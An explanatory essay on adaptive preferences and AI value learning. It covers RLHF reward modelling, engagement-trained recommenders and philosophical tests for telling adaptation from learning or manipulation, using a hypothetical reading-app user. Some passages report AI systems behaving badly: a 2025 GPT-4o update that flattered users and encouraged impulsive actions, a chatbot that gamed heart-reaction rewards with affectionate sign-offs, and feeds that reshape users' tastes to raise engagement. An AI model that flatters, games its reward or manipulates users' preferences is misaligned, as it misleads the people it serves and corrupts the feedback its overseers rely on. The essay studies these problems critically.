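# Adaptive preferences and learning human values from feedback the system has shaped

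## What are adaptive preferences, and how does a system learn from people's preferences?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person has because of which options were available to her. For example, someone may have no wish to see a play because she grew up far from any theatre. Such preferences are a problem for any method that judges people's circumstances by asking what they want. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because they train systems on the choices and ratings of people who may have spent months using earlier versions of those systems.

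The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982), which begins with the fable of the fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In the form of utilitarianism Elster considers, an arrangement is judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced that he will never eat them. Elster asks why the satisfaction of wants should decide a choice when the wants may themselves be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". In the fable, the fox's exclusion from the grapes has already shaped the preference that was meant to help decide who gets them.

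In this literature, a person prefers A to B when she ranks A above B. Her option set, which economists often call the "feasible set", contains the alternatives she can choose among, or believes she can. Belief matters because the fox's conviction that he couldn't reach the grapes would have affected him the same way even if there had been a ladder behind the vine that he hadn't noticed. Satisfying a preference for A over B means bringing about A rather than B, whether or not anyone feels content as a result.

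Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices and call these revealed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that, according to a family of theorems, a utility function can represent any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. The function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. But a choice reveals only how someone ranks the options available to them. When the fox walks away from grapes he cannot reach, we learn nothing about how he ranks grapes against other food.

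Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, brought the point into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. He gave three reasons against aligning a system with revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should behave, and their preferences are adaptive. He warned that a system that responds to preferences alone could act on "data that is heavily compromised".

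### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based value learning means inferring what a system should aim at from people's choices, comparisons, ratings or behaviour. For language models, the best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes RLHF as a loop of data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action in each situation; a chatbot's policy determines how it replies to a prompt.

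The loop starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. It produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes labellers who mark how strongly they favour an answer on a scale of up to eight points, which the developers then reduce to a win or loss. He also notes that the winning answer need not be correct or even good, only preferred to the other one. The labeller's option set is limited to two answers that the model itself produced.

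The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score and takes the labellers' place during training. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability that a person will prefer A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that A will win with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

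Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the score stands for whatever aspects of an answer the annotator used, so a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measure.

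The formula is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, a general model of how people choose. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost never make mistakes. With two options and β = 1, the model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula. It therefore allows for random mistakes but assumes that the person's underlying ranking is fixed. If every labeller's ranking shifts in the same direction, the fitted model will treat the shift as a change in how good the answers are.

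Next the developers train the language model using the reward model. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because strong optimisation of a proxy such as the reward model tends to exploit the proxy's flaws.

Developers then collect more feedback. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which adds new comparisons during training. Lambert reports that comparisons help most when they concern outputs from the current family of models, which encourages developers to collect feedback in repeated rounds. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

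Who gives the new feedback matters. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, and a labeller need not be a regular user of the product. Lambert also mentions that a labeller's preferences can shift while labelling many examples in a row, although the usual analysis treats each label as independent. Some training uses no human judgement, as when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert's opening chapter presents RLHF as only one part of what developers now do after a model's initial training.

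Companies also train models on feedback from their own users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes had together weakened the signal that held such behaviour in check, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It gave no evidence on whether earlier versions of ChatGPT had changed what users liked.

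### Learning from clicks

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, mostly learn without asking people to compare options. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes the usual division of feedback into explicit and implicit. Users give explicit feedback when they state their preferences, for instance in ratings or answers to questions. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which a system infers their preferences, and modern recommenders rely heavily on it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes recommenders as trained to predict clicks, views and other engagement, on the assumption that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want or need.

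The social network X, for example, published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to xAI's documentation of the *X algorithm*, a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a weighted sum of those probabilities determines the post's rank. *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the same calculation in an earlier release. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

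Both methods infer a reward from choices, but an RLHF labeller has read two whole answers before she chooses, while a click often comes before the person has read anything and reflects a momentary impulse. People can also click only on what the system shows them. Designers typically treat implicit feedback as positive only, so an article that the ranking left out gets no positive signal. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes revealed preferences, which are choices within the options a person notices, from considered preferences, which are the choices the person would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. For example, many users engage with online outrage even though they deplore it.

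Some chatbot training now falls between the two methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict the probability of a heart, then trained the chatbot on that score together with scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Its tone also became bubblier, and strong optimisation produced sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without improving the answers. The team had chosen hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week, but this is only a correlation, and people return to a product for many reasons.

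### Mara and the reading app

Suppose Mara installs a reading app that carries short clips and long articles. The app fills her feed with clips and hides nearly all the articles. Occasionally it shows her a clip beside an article and asks which she rates higher. She picks the clip four times in ten in her first month and eight times in ten a year later, and the developers use her ratings to train the next version. If they fit the Bradley–Terry model to her answers alone, the clip's score is 0.41 below the article's in the first month and 1.39 above it after the year. Training on the later scores would tend to make the next version show her even fewer articles.

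Suppose also that the app caused the change, and that Mara would have kept preferring articles if they had stayed in her feed. Her later ratings are then system-shaped feedback, which means ratings, choices or clicks that the system's earlier or present outputs have made different from what they would otherwise have been. In a real case, nobody could observe how she would have rated things that year with articles in her feed, and a new job or a new baby might have changed her ratings just as much.

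Even if we stipulate the cause, the ratings don't show what changed in Mara. Her values may have changed, so that she used to care about getting to the bottom of a subject and now cares more about speed and variety. That would be adaptation in Elster's sense.

Her beliefs about the options may have changed instead. Perhaps the few articles she saw were dull, so she concluded that the app's articles are generally dull, though she would still love a good one. Elster distinguishes such cases from adaptive preferences, as he does learning, manipulation and deliberate self-change. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, which opens Elster's later book chapter, also called *Sour grapes*, the grapes look ripe but the fox calls them too green. He has misjudged the grapes, but his taste in fruit may not have changed. Elster also gives the example of a man who misses a promotion. The man misperceives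 his situation if he tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, but he changes his evaluation of the top job if he decides that it is not worth having.

It may also be that only her reporting has changed. Perhaps the app now asks its question after twenty minutes of clips, when she is too tired to think about an article. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people express different preferences depending on whether they must choose between options, rate them or price them. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although both rates describe the same odds.

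Kanwal and Tran take such findings to show that asking for a preference helps to form it, which makes it harder to separate what Mara values from what she reports. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) asks whether the "true" values behind distorted answers correspond to anything real, and raises the concern that someone could abuse the power to correct answers by removing inconvenient ones. But we can distinguish Mara's values from her reports without assuming a fixed ranking in her head, as long as different things would bring her old ratings back. A month of good articles would restore them if her beliefs had changed, and a better-timed question would restore them if her reporting had changed. If neither had any effect, it would be more likely that her values had changed.

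The reward model receives the same eight picks in ten in every case. The formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) likewise puts preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects a person's evaluation. That is enough to study whether a system gains by changing the state, but not to determine whether the change left her worse off.

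The app helped to produce the ratings Mara gives after a year of using it, so it is unclear whether we can use them to evaluate the app at all. If we can't, we could instead use what she would want with full information and time to reflect, what she would have wanted if she had never installed the app, or only those of her present preferences that she formed in an acceptable way.

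## How can adaptation be told apart from learning, manipulation and deliberate change?

If Mara ranks clips above articles after a year with the app, we can't tell from her ranking alone how she came to hold it. Another user might rank them the same way after trying plenty of both, or because she had decided to spend her evenings on lighter things. Elster's 1982 essay *Sour grapes* compares adaptation with five processes that have similar causes or similar results, and proposes tests for detecting adaptation.

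### Elster's five contrasts

Wishful thinking relieves frustration as adaptation does, but it changes a person's beliefs rather than her values. Checking whether a belief is true won't always reveal wishful thinking. For example, a man may have good evidence that he will be promoted but expect it only because he longs for it.

Elster takes a harder case from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US troops that found more frustration over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Good prospects may have encouraged unrealistic hopes, which would be wishful thinking. Or men who had stopped wanting promotion while it was out of reach may have begun to want it again once it was possible, which Elster calls a release from adaptive preferences.

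Some changes fit neither description well. In *Self-Management* (2021), the philosopher Luc Bovens imagines a friend who flies between New York and Boston for work and pities anyone who takes the train. Her company then makes her take the train, and a year later she finds it quite nice. She may have come to believe that the train is faster, or she may have grown to like it. She may also have started to think about carbon emissions, which she had known about but ignored. Bovens calls this last change a shift of frame, and he thinks people usually do a bit of each, often without noticing. Mara could change in the same way if a year of clips made her think first of how long an article takes to read.

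Precommitment means deliberately restricting one's own options. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Their preference causes the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction causes the preference. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation, as when a couple later wants to stay together only because leaving has become so hard. If Mara had chosen the app because she wanted a feed of nothing but clips, her preference would have caused the restriction, at least at first.

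In deliberate character planning, a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and sets out to change what she wants. Elster has in mind Stoic and Buddhist practices. The planner acts on a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, while the fox has only a drive that reduces his discomfort without his noticing. The results often differ too. A man in an imperfect marriage can adapt by dwelling on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he can plan by cultivating the good points of the woman who accepted him. People who adapt also tend to overshoot and want even less than they could get. But these are only tendencies, and Elster concedes that in general we have to look at how the want formed.

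Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), objects that Elster distinguishes too sharply between deliberate and unconscious changes in preference. Most of the cases Breakey has in mind fall somewhere in between. Someone who burns old photographs after a break-up, or tells herself to make the best of things, is consciously shaping her wants, but she isn't following anything like a Stoic's regimen.

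Adaptation also differs from manipulation, in which other people deliberately shape someone's wants. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is getting people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster replied that rulers may well benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this benefit doesn't explain the contentment. The subjects adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable. Adaptation is therefore endogenous, or from within the person, while manipulation comes from outside.

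### The farm labourer and the reversibility test

Elster offers a test for telling adaptation apart from learning. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but prefers life in the country, so economists would normally say moving him to the city makes him worse off. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that an initial reluctance to move may not last. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city.

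A farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. To find out, Elster would ask what happens if he goes back to the farm. If he learned something, the return will not by itself stop him preferring the city. If he adapted, he will come to prefer the country again.

Elster claims only that reversibility is the most useful sign for telling the two processes apart in cases like this one, and he warns against treating it as a definition. Addiction can also produce a lasting change, and a change produced by learning may not last. The labourer might change his mind again after learning more about both places, or he might forget much of what he learned.

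Breakey explains why sour grapes should reverse so quickly. On his account, people get into the habit of thinking about the defects of whatever they can't have and regard it with scorn or dislike, but their original desire remains. When the grapes come within reach, the fox can drop the scorn and admit that he wanted them all along. If this is right, how quickly the preference returns matters as well as whether it returns.

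If a month of good articles brings back Mara's old ratings, she may have been released from adaptation, or she may have stopped believing that the app's articles were dull. Elster allows for the second explanation when he says that more learning can reverse what someone has learned. The speed of the change would help tell the two apart. If she began choosing articles as soon as they reappeared, before reading any, adaptation would be the better explanation. If she changed only after reading several good ones, she would more likely have corrected a mistaken belief.

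If the old preference does not return, the result is ambiguous too. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adjust to their users, treats the short-term effects of personalisation as generally reversible but makes a partial exception for manipulation. One brief interaction rarely changes behaviour for long, but it can lead someone to adopt or trust a system, and such decisions are hard to undo. If Mara cancelled her newspaper subscription during the year, putting articles back in the app would not restore the options she started with, so her preference for clips might persist even though it was adaptive.

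### Freedom to do otherwise

Elster also proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to move. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it and free not to, and knows all this, then her want "cannot be shaped by necessity". Passing the test rules out only adaptation, because her want may still have some other disreputable cause.

Elster also offers weaker evidence. Someone who wants many things she cannot have has evidently not adapted all her wants to her options, so we can be a little more confident about her other wants, including those where she had no alternative. He becomes suspicious when a person has few options, or when the best thing she can get is also the best thing she can imagine. If Mara kept complaining about the lack of articles, adaptation would be less likely than if she thought her feed was perfect.

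When the app shows Mara a clip beside an article and asks her to choose, she is free to pick either, so on a literal reading she passes the test every time. But she formed her preference over a year in which she saw hardly any articles, and being free to choose now doesn't undo the effects of that year. The test works only if people's wants change as quickly as their options do. Elster's closing remarks support looking further back. He recalls Aristotle's view that, to judge what someone does now, we may need to know whether she had a free choice at some earlier stage.

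Even for the year as a whole, the answer depends on which options we count. The app offered her few articles, but she could have opened a newspaper. She would pass Elster's test if she knew that, but not if she assumed that the app was showing her everything worth reading.

### The no-reversal condition

Elster's third test compares a person's whole ranking under two option sets. It says that her preferences are autonomous, or truly her own, only if no pair of options strictly changes places:

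$$\text{for no } x, y: \quad x \succ_1 y \ \text{ and } \ y \succ_2 x$$

Here ≻₁ and ≻₂ mean "strictly preferred" under the first and second option sets. When the fox gives up on the grapes, for example, he shouldn't also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Elster offers the condition "quite tentatively".

Suppose Mara's feed at first has investigations, essays, news clips and comedy clips, and the app then removes the investigations and essays. The table shows three ways her ranking might change. ">" means she prefers one option to the next, and "=" means she is indifferent between them.

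| Feed | Mara's ranking | Strictly reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | investigation > essay > news clip = comedy clip | (starting point) |
| Clips only, change A | investigation = essay = news clip > comedy clip | none |
| Clips only, change B | essay > investigation = news clip = comedy clip | investigation and essay |
| Clips only, change C | news clip > comedy clip > investigation > essay | each kind of article with each kind of clip |

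Every part of change A meets the condition. Mara now values news clips as highly as articles, which Elster would count as a reasonable upgrading of what is available. She no longer distinguishes investigations from essays, but she doesn't need to while she can't get either. She has also begun to distinguish two kinds of clip, which is useful now that she chooses between them every day.

Change B violates the condition because losing both kinds of article gives her no reason to reverse her ranking of them. Change C is an overshoot because she now ranks every clip above every article, when she could have become content with the new feed by being indifferent between the two.

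In Elster's own example, a free civilian ranks being a civilian first, being a prisoner in a concentration camp second and being a guard there last. Once he is inside the camp and can only be a prisoner or a guard, he comes to rank guard first, civilian second and prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between civilian and prisoner while still ranking guard last, Elster would have seen "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

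The condition does not distinguish adaptation from learning. A labourer who discovers that he loves the city also strictly reverses his preference between two options, and Elster thinks social choice should rest on such informed preferences. A reversal is therefore a reason to look for adaptation, but the reversibility test is still needed to rule out learning. The condition can also miss adaptation that stops at indifference. The fox might unconsciously lower his valuation of grapes only until he likes them as much as blackberries, which would not reverse his preference.

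Mara's ratings did reverse, since she went from picking the clip four times in ten to picking it eight times in ten. The condition would have allowed a move to five in ten, which would have meant indifference. But the condition is about her preferences, and those may not have reversed if she was only tired when the app asked her.

### Colburn's covert influence

Elster lists processes that undermine autonomy and treats the preferences that remain as autonomous, without saying what makes them so. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers this circular because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why adaptation belongs on the list.

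Colburn also finds three attempts in Elster's work to separate adaptation from character planning, and rejects all three. The first is that adaptation is a causal process, but planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the formation of most preferences, including the desire for food or sleep. The third is that drives produce adaptation while second-order desires produce planning. Colburn answers this with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to obey her husband wants to be rid of her wish not to wash the dishes. That second-order desire may itself be an adaptation to a society that gave her few alternatives.

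For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and covert influence undermines it. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while she is unaware of it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film. People leave wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If the manager tells a woman in the audience about the adverts, she may give up the desire or find her own reasons for keeping it, but in either case the adverts alone no longer explain what she wants.

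The fox fits this account because he could not go on calling the grapes sour if he knew that his only reason for thinking so was that they were out of reach. Character planning doesn't fit it, since the planner knows what she is doing. Colburn adds that the planner's methods may be covert as long as her decision to use them isn't. For example, a person who fails to change by her own efforts may ask an expert to use covert techniques on her.

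Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. He notes that what first caused a preference may differ from what sustains it. The woman in the cinema may now want ice cream for reasons she fully understands, even though she would never have thought of it without the adverts. Bruckner also reports a referee's observation that people can adjust to their options without any covert influence. He suggests reading Colburn as explaining what is wrong with some adaptive preferences, which seems the most defensible version of the view.

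Mara's example shows why the narrower version is safer. Suppose she calls articles boring, and the true explanation is that she has hardly seen one all year. She could not easily keep that opinion once she knew its cause, so the influence is covert. But suppose instead that a year of clips has given her a taste for them. She could know this and like them no less, just as people know they love certain dishes because they grew up with them. This preference would pass Colburn's test, although the options in her feed shaped it just as much.

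*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) similarly argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence includes some legitimate processes and misses some real manipulation. Colburn partly avoids the first problem because he objects only to influences that must stay hidden, but his account still misses manipulation that works in the open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the example of a guilt trip, which can work even when the victim sees what is happening. An app would be just as open if it warned Mara that skipping tonight's clips would end her 200-day streak.

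### Bovens and Zimmerman on where to draw the line

Bovens had drawn the line differently in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), arguing that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. In Colburn's summary, the fox changes his attitude to a particular thing without rethinking what he values in things of that kind, while the planner can also change the reasons behind her ranking.

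*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens with an example about cars. A buyer with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than an elegant interior. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, he may sensibly buy the elegant one, but he has no reason to start caring less about fuel efficiency, because his commute is still long. By this standard, Mara's preferences would be incoherent if she still cared most about understanding a subject in depth but ranked a one-minute clip above a thorough article on it. If she had also come to care more about variety than depth, her preferences would be coherent, but we would need to know whether anything except the missing articles had given her a reason to change.

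The philosopher David Zimmerman objected that Bovens misses some forms of adaptation by looking at the content of the preferences. An adaptation that changed Mara's reasons along with her ranking would leave no incoherence to find. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003), Zimmerman also rejects the idea that preferences are autonomous if we induce them in ourselves but not if others do. The fox changes his own preferences, and so does a person who deliberately gives up her desires because oppression has left her no way to satisfy them, which Zimmerman calls self-abnegation. He contrasts this with character building, in which a person's own values guide the change.

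Self-abnegation is a problem for both Elster and Colburn because it is deliberate and open. If Mara could neither find articles in the app nor afford them elsewhere, and so trained herself to stop wanting them, she would fit their descriptions of character planning. For Zimmerman, it would matter whether she was pursuing something she valued, such as quieter evenings, or had merely given in. He admits that exactly how the two differ remains unclear, and most people in Mara's position would probably be doing some of both.

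### When a system restricts and persuades at once

Elster's contrast between adaptation and manipulation is difficult to apply to a feed, because it assumes that we can separate a shortage of options from an attempt to change someone's mind. When the app puts a clip at the top of the screen, it promotes the clip and pushes an article out of sight at the same time. Kanwal and Tran describe how interfaces affect what people want by making some actions easy and others difficult. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that a platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement, personalise its persuasion, and make leaving psychologically difficult. Making it difficult to leave restricts people's options, while personalised persuasion works directly on their wants.

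Mara's case therefore has features of both. Her own tendency to become content with what she has may partly explain the change in her preferences, as in Elster's account of subjects and rulers. But the app created the shortage, and it may also have promoted clips in ways that would have influenced her even with a full feed.

It is also unclear whether anyone meant to change Mara's taste. Elster doubted that rulers could produce contentment in their subjects by deliberately aiming at it. Developers can do so without aiming at it, by training a system to increase viewing time and never considering what will happen to anyone's taste for articles. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) separates four questions: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it has intent, whether its influence is covert, and whether it does harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* cites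 a working definition under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. An app that promoted clips because people like Mara tend to click on them could change her taste without any plan that involved changing it. By Elster's standard, that change would not be manipulation, since nobody made it deliberately, but it would not be purely endogenous either.

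The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This is difficult partly because people sometimes want a system to change them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that, because users often consent to such changes, recommenders should learn users' meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) rather than avoid all changes. If Mara asked the app to help her learn to enjoy long articles, the app would be a tool for her own character planning.

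### What developers could measure

Developers could collect the data for the reversibility test with an ordinary experiment. They could restore articles to the feeds of a randomly chosen half of their clip-heavy users and leave the other half's feeds unchanged. New jobs and new babies would affect both groups about equally, so a clear difference in later ratings would be due to the feed. The result would be an average, so it would not show whether Mara herself had adapted.

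The same experiment could supply data for the no-reversal condition if users rated the same pairs under both feeds. The developers would have to include pairs of articles, since they would otherwise miss change B in the table. They would also need many ratings from each person. Someone who is indifferent has more than a one-in-three chance of picking the clip four times or fewer out of ten, so Mara's first ten answers couldn't establish that she preferred articles. With a hundred answers, the chance of forty clips or fewer would be only about 3%. But asking so often may change the preferences being measured. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that choosing an option can make people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain.

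Elster suggests looking for people whose preferences vary systematically with their options. He expects only a crude correlation, because someone may adapt in one situation and not in another.

To apply the freedom test, the developers could check the app's records for what it offered Mara, but they would have to ask her what she thought she could find elsewhere. They could partly test for covert influence by telling some users that the app had hidden articles from them. If those users' preference for clips then fell sharply, it had probably depended on their not knowing. If it persisted, the developers would learn less, because users may have found new reasons for an old preference, as Colburn's cinema example allows.

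The developers cannot answer the questions that Bovens and Zimmerman raise from clicks and ratings alone. They would need to know what Mara values in what she reads, and whether she gave up articles for the sake of something she cares about. They could interview her, but after a year with the app, her account of her reasons may have changed along with her ratings.

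## Does a preference count for less because it was adapted to few options?

Even if the developers could show that Mara's taste for clips was an adaptation to a feed with hardly any articles, it would still be her taste. She could reasonably ask why it should count for less than one she had formed with plenty of articles to choose from. Philosophers have mostly debated this question through cases where people had far more at stake, such as women who accepted unfair pay or did not think of themselves as malnourished.

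### The case for discounting adapted preferences

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln in India that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not complain. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and this did not strike her as wrong either. As Martha Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* (2000), Jayamma knew that this was how things were and would be, so she didn't waste energy getting upset.

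A government that judged the kiln by its workers' satisfaction would find nothing to correct in Jayamma's case. "Subjective welfarism" is Nussbaum's name for the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that social choice should combine them in some way. She objects that, on this view, no one can criticise an unjust institution once its victims have accepted it. But she also rejects the opposite view, "platonism", which gives people's wants no role in justifying what is good, because she thinks it gives too little weight to what people have learned from their own lives.

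Nussbaum instead proposes a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things, such as being healthy and safe from violence. She argues that governments should secure these opportunities even for people who do not ask for them, but that each person may decide whether to use them. She limits her argument to basic political principles and allows that preferences may be a valuable guide in other matters, which probably include Mara's choice between clips and articles.

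In *One man's rags are another man's riches*, Burchardt (2004) states the worry that Sen and Nussbaum share without relying on a list of capabilities. If people's satisfaction depends on their expectations, and past deprivation or wealth has shaped those expectations, then their satisfaction is not an independent measure of how fair the starting distribution was. Someone who has always been poor may be content with an income that would dismay someone who has always been rich.

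### Do deprived people adapt?

Sen drew on a comparison of widows and widowers in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. The widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness. But as Begon reports in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), only 2.5% of them described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Officials who allocated healthcare by these answers would have put the widowers first, even though they were healthier.

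The gap does not show that the widows wanted good health any less. They may have believed that their health was normal for women, or thought it improper to complain. The comparison also covers only a single year, so it cannot show how the same women would have answered before they were deprived.

Near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not considered themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, and began protecting their food from flies. They told Nussbaum the biggest change was that they were cleaner, and she adds that they would not choose to go back.

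These are recollections from conversations, and there was no comparison village. They also suggest that much of the women's earlier contentment came from not knowing life could be different. If so, the programme corrected their beliefs, and their underlying wish to be healthy may never have changed.

Breakey raises a related doubt about another of Nussbaum's cases. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage because she thought that abuse, though painful and bad, was part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that she never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it but had learned that her wishes made no difference, or perhaps that they didn't matter. He calls this resignation and thinks it explains many of Sen and Nussbaum's cases. A government that wanted to satisfy Vasanti's preferences would then have no reason to discount them. It would need to find out what they were, which would be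 hard if she had stopped mentioning them.

Jayamma's case is less clear, because her silence could mean either that she wanted equal pay but had given up on getting it, or that she had stopped wanting it.

A better test would follow the same people for years to see whether those now in similar circumstances judge their lives differently because of what they were used to. Burchardt did this with ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, examining how people's past affects their view of their finances. Such research can show whether satisfaction depends on past circumstances, but more data would not settle the moral question of whether satisfaction shaped this way should count for less.

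### Is adaptation itself the problem?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if preferences like Jayamma's are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are problematic.

Harmless adaptations give this view some support. Nussbaum herself mentions a child who gives up the wish to fly like a bird, and adults who stop hoping to be the world's best opera singer. These people changed what they wanted because they couldn't have it, and they are better off for it. The view also gets support from the hypothetical case of a second worker at the kiln who could have taken a well-paid job elsewhere but accepts low wages because a preacher has convinced her that women deserve less. Her preference is not adaptive, yet it is no better evidence than Jayamma's that the wages are fair.

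Nussbaum concludes that we need a theory of justice to tell us which adaptations to worry about. On her view, Jayamma's acceptance is a bad guide because of what Jayamma accepts. Begon replies that what a person accepts can't be the whole answer, because the same preference can seem suspect in one person and not in another. A woman who chose a religious order over other options may want few possessions, and so may a woman in a patriarchal society who has never been allowed any. Begon distrusts only the second woman's preference, because she has never experienced what she rejects. Having few options would then matter mainly because it keeps people uninformed. Most of Dorsey's point would still hold, since people can be just as uninformed for other reasons.

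Before his reply to Colburn about covert influence, Bruckner had defended many adaptive preferences directly. According to Breakey, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and still loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

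The test does exclude some adaptations. Breakey borrows a case from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in which fourteen-year-old girls notice that men value them only for giving pleasure and so put all their hopes into their looks. They have misjudged their chances of happiness, and Breakey expects they would not endorse the preference if they understood this.

It is hard to say how much reflection the test should require. If it requires very little, people could endorse almost anything, including preferences that contradict each other, but nobody could pass if they had to know everything about every alternative. Even when a preference passes, we may learn little from it about the situation behind it. Jayamma might decide after careful thought that she was wise not to spend her life being angry about her wages, and she could be right even though the wages were unfair.

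### Disabled people's testimony

Discounting adapted preferences can also give officials an excuse to ignore the people they most need to hear from. Many disabled people value their lives and would not choose to be without their disability. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that anyone who follows Nussbaum's approach must dismiss this testimony. If physical health and the use of the senses are central capabilities, then a deaf woman lacks something essential, and her preference for her own life looks like an adaptation to that lack.

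Begon agrees that dismissing her would be unjustified and insulting, and also sees a danger of circularity. Nussbaum wants people with reliable preferences to agree on the list of capabilities, but she seems to count their preferences as reliable only if they already value what is on the list.

Barnes would distrust preferences that come from outside influences, such as mistreatment, and trust those that come from facts about the person herself, such as her sex or sexuality. She counts disability as one of these facts. Begon finds this too simple because much of what limits a deaf person comes from outside, for example from schools that put teaching her to lip-read ahead of the rest of her education.

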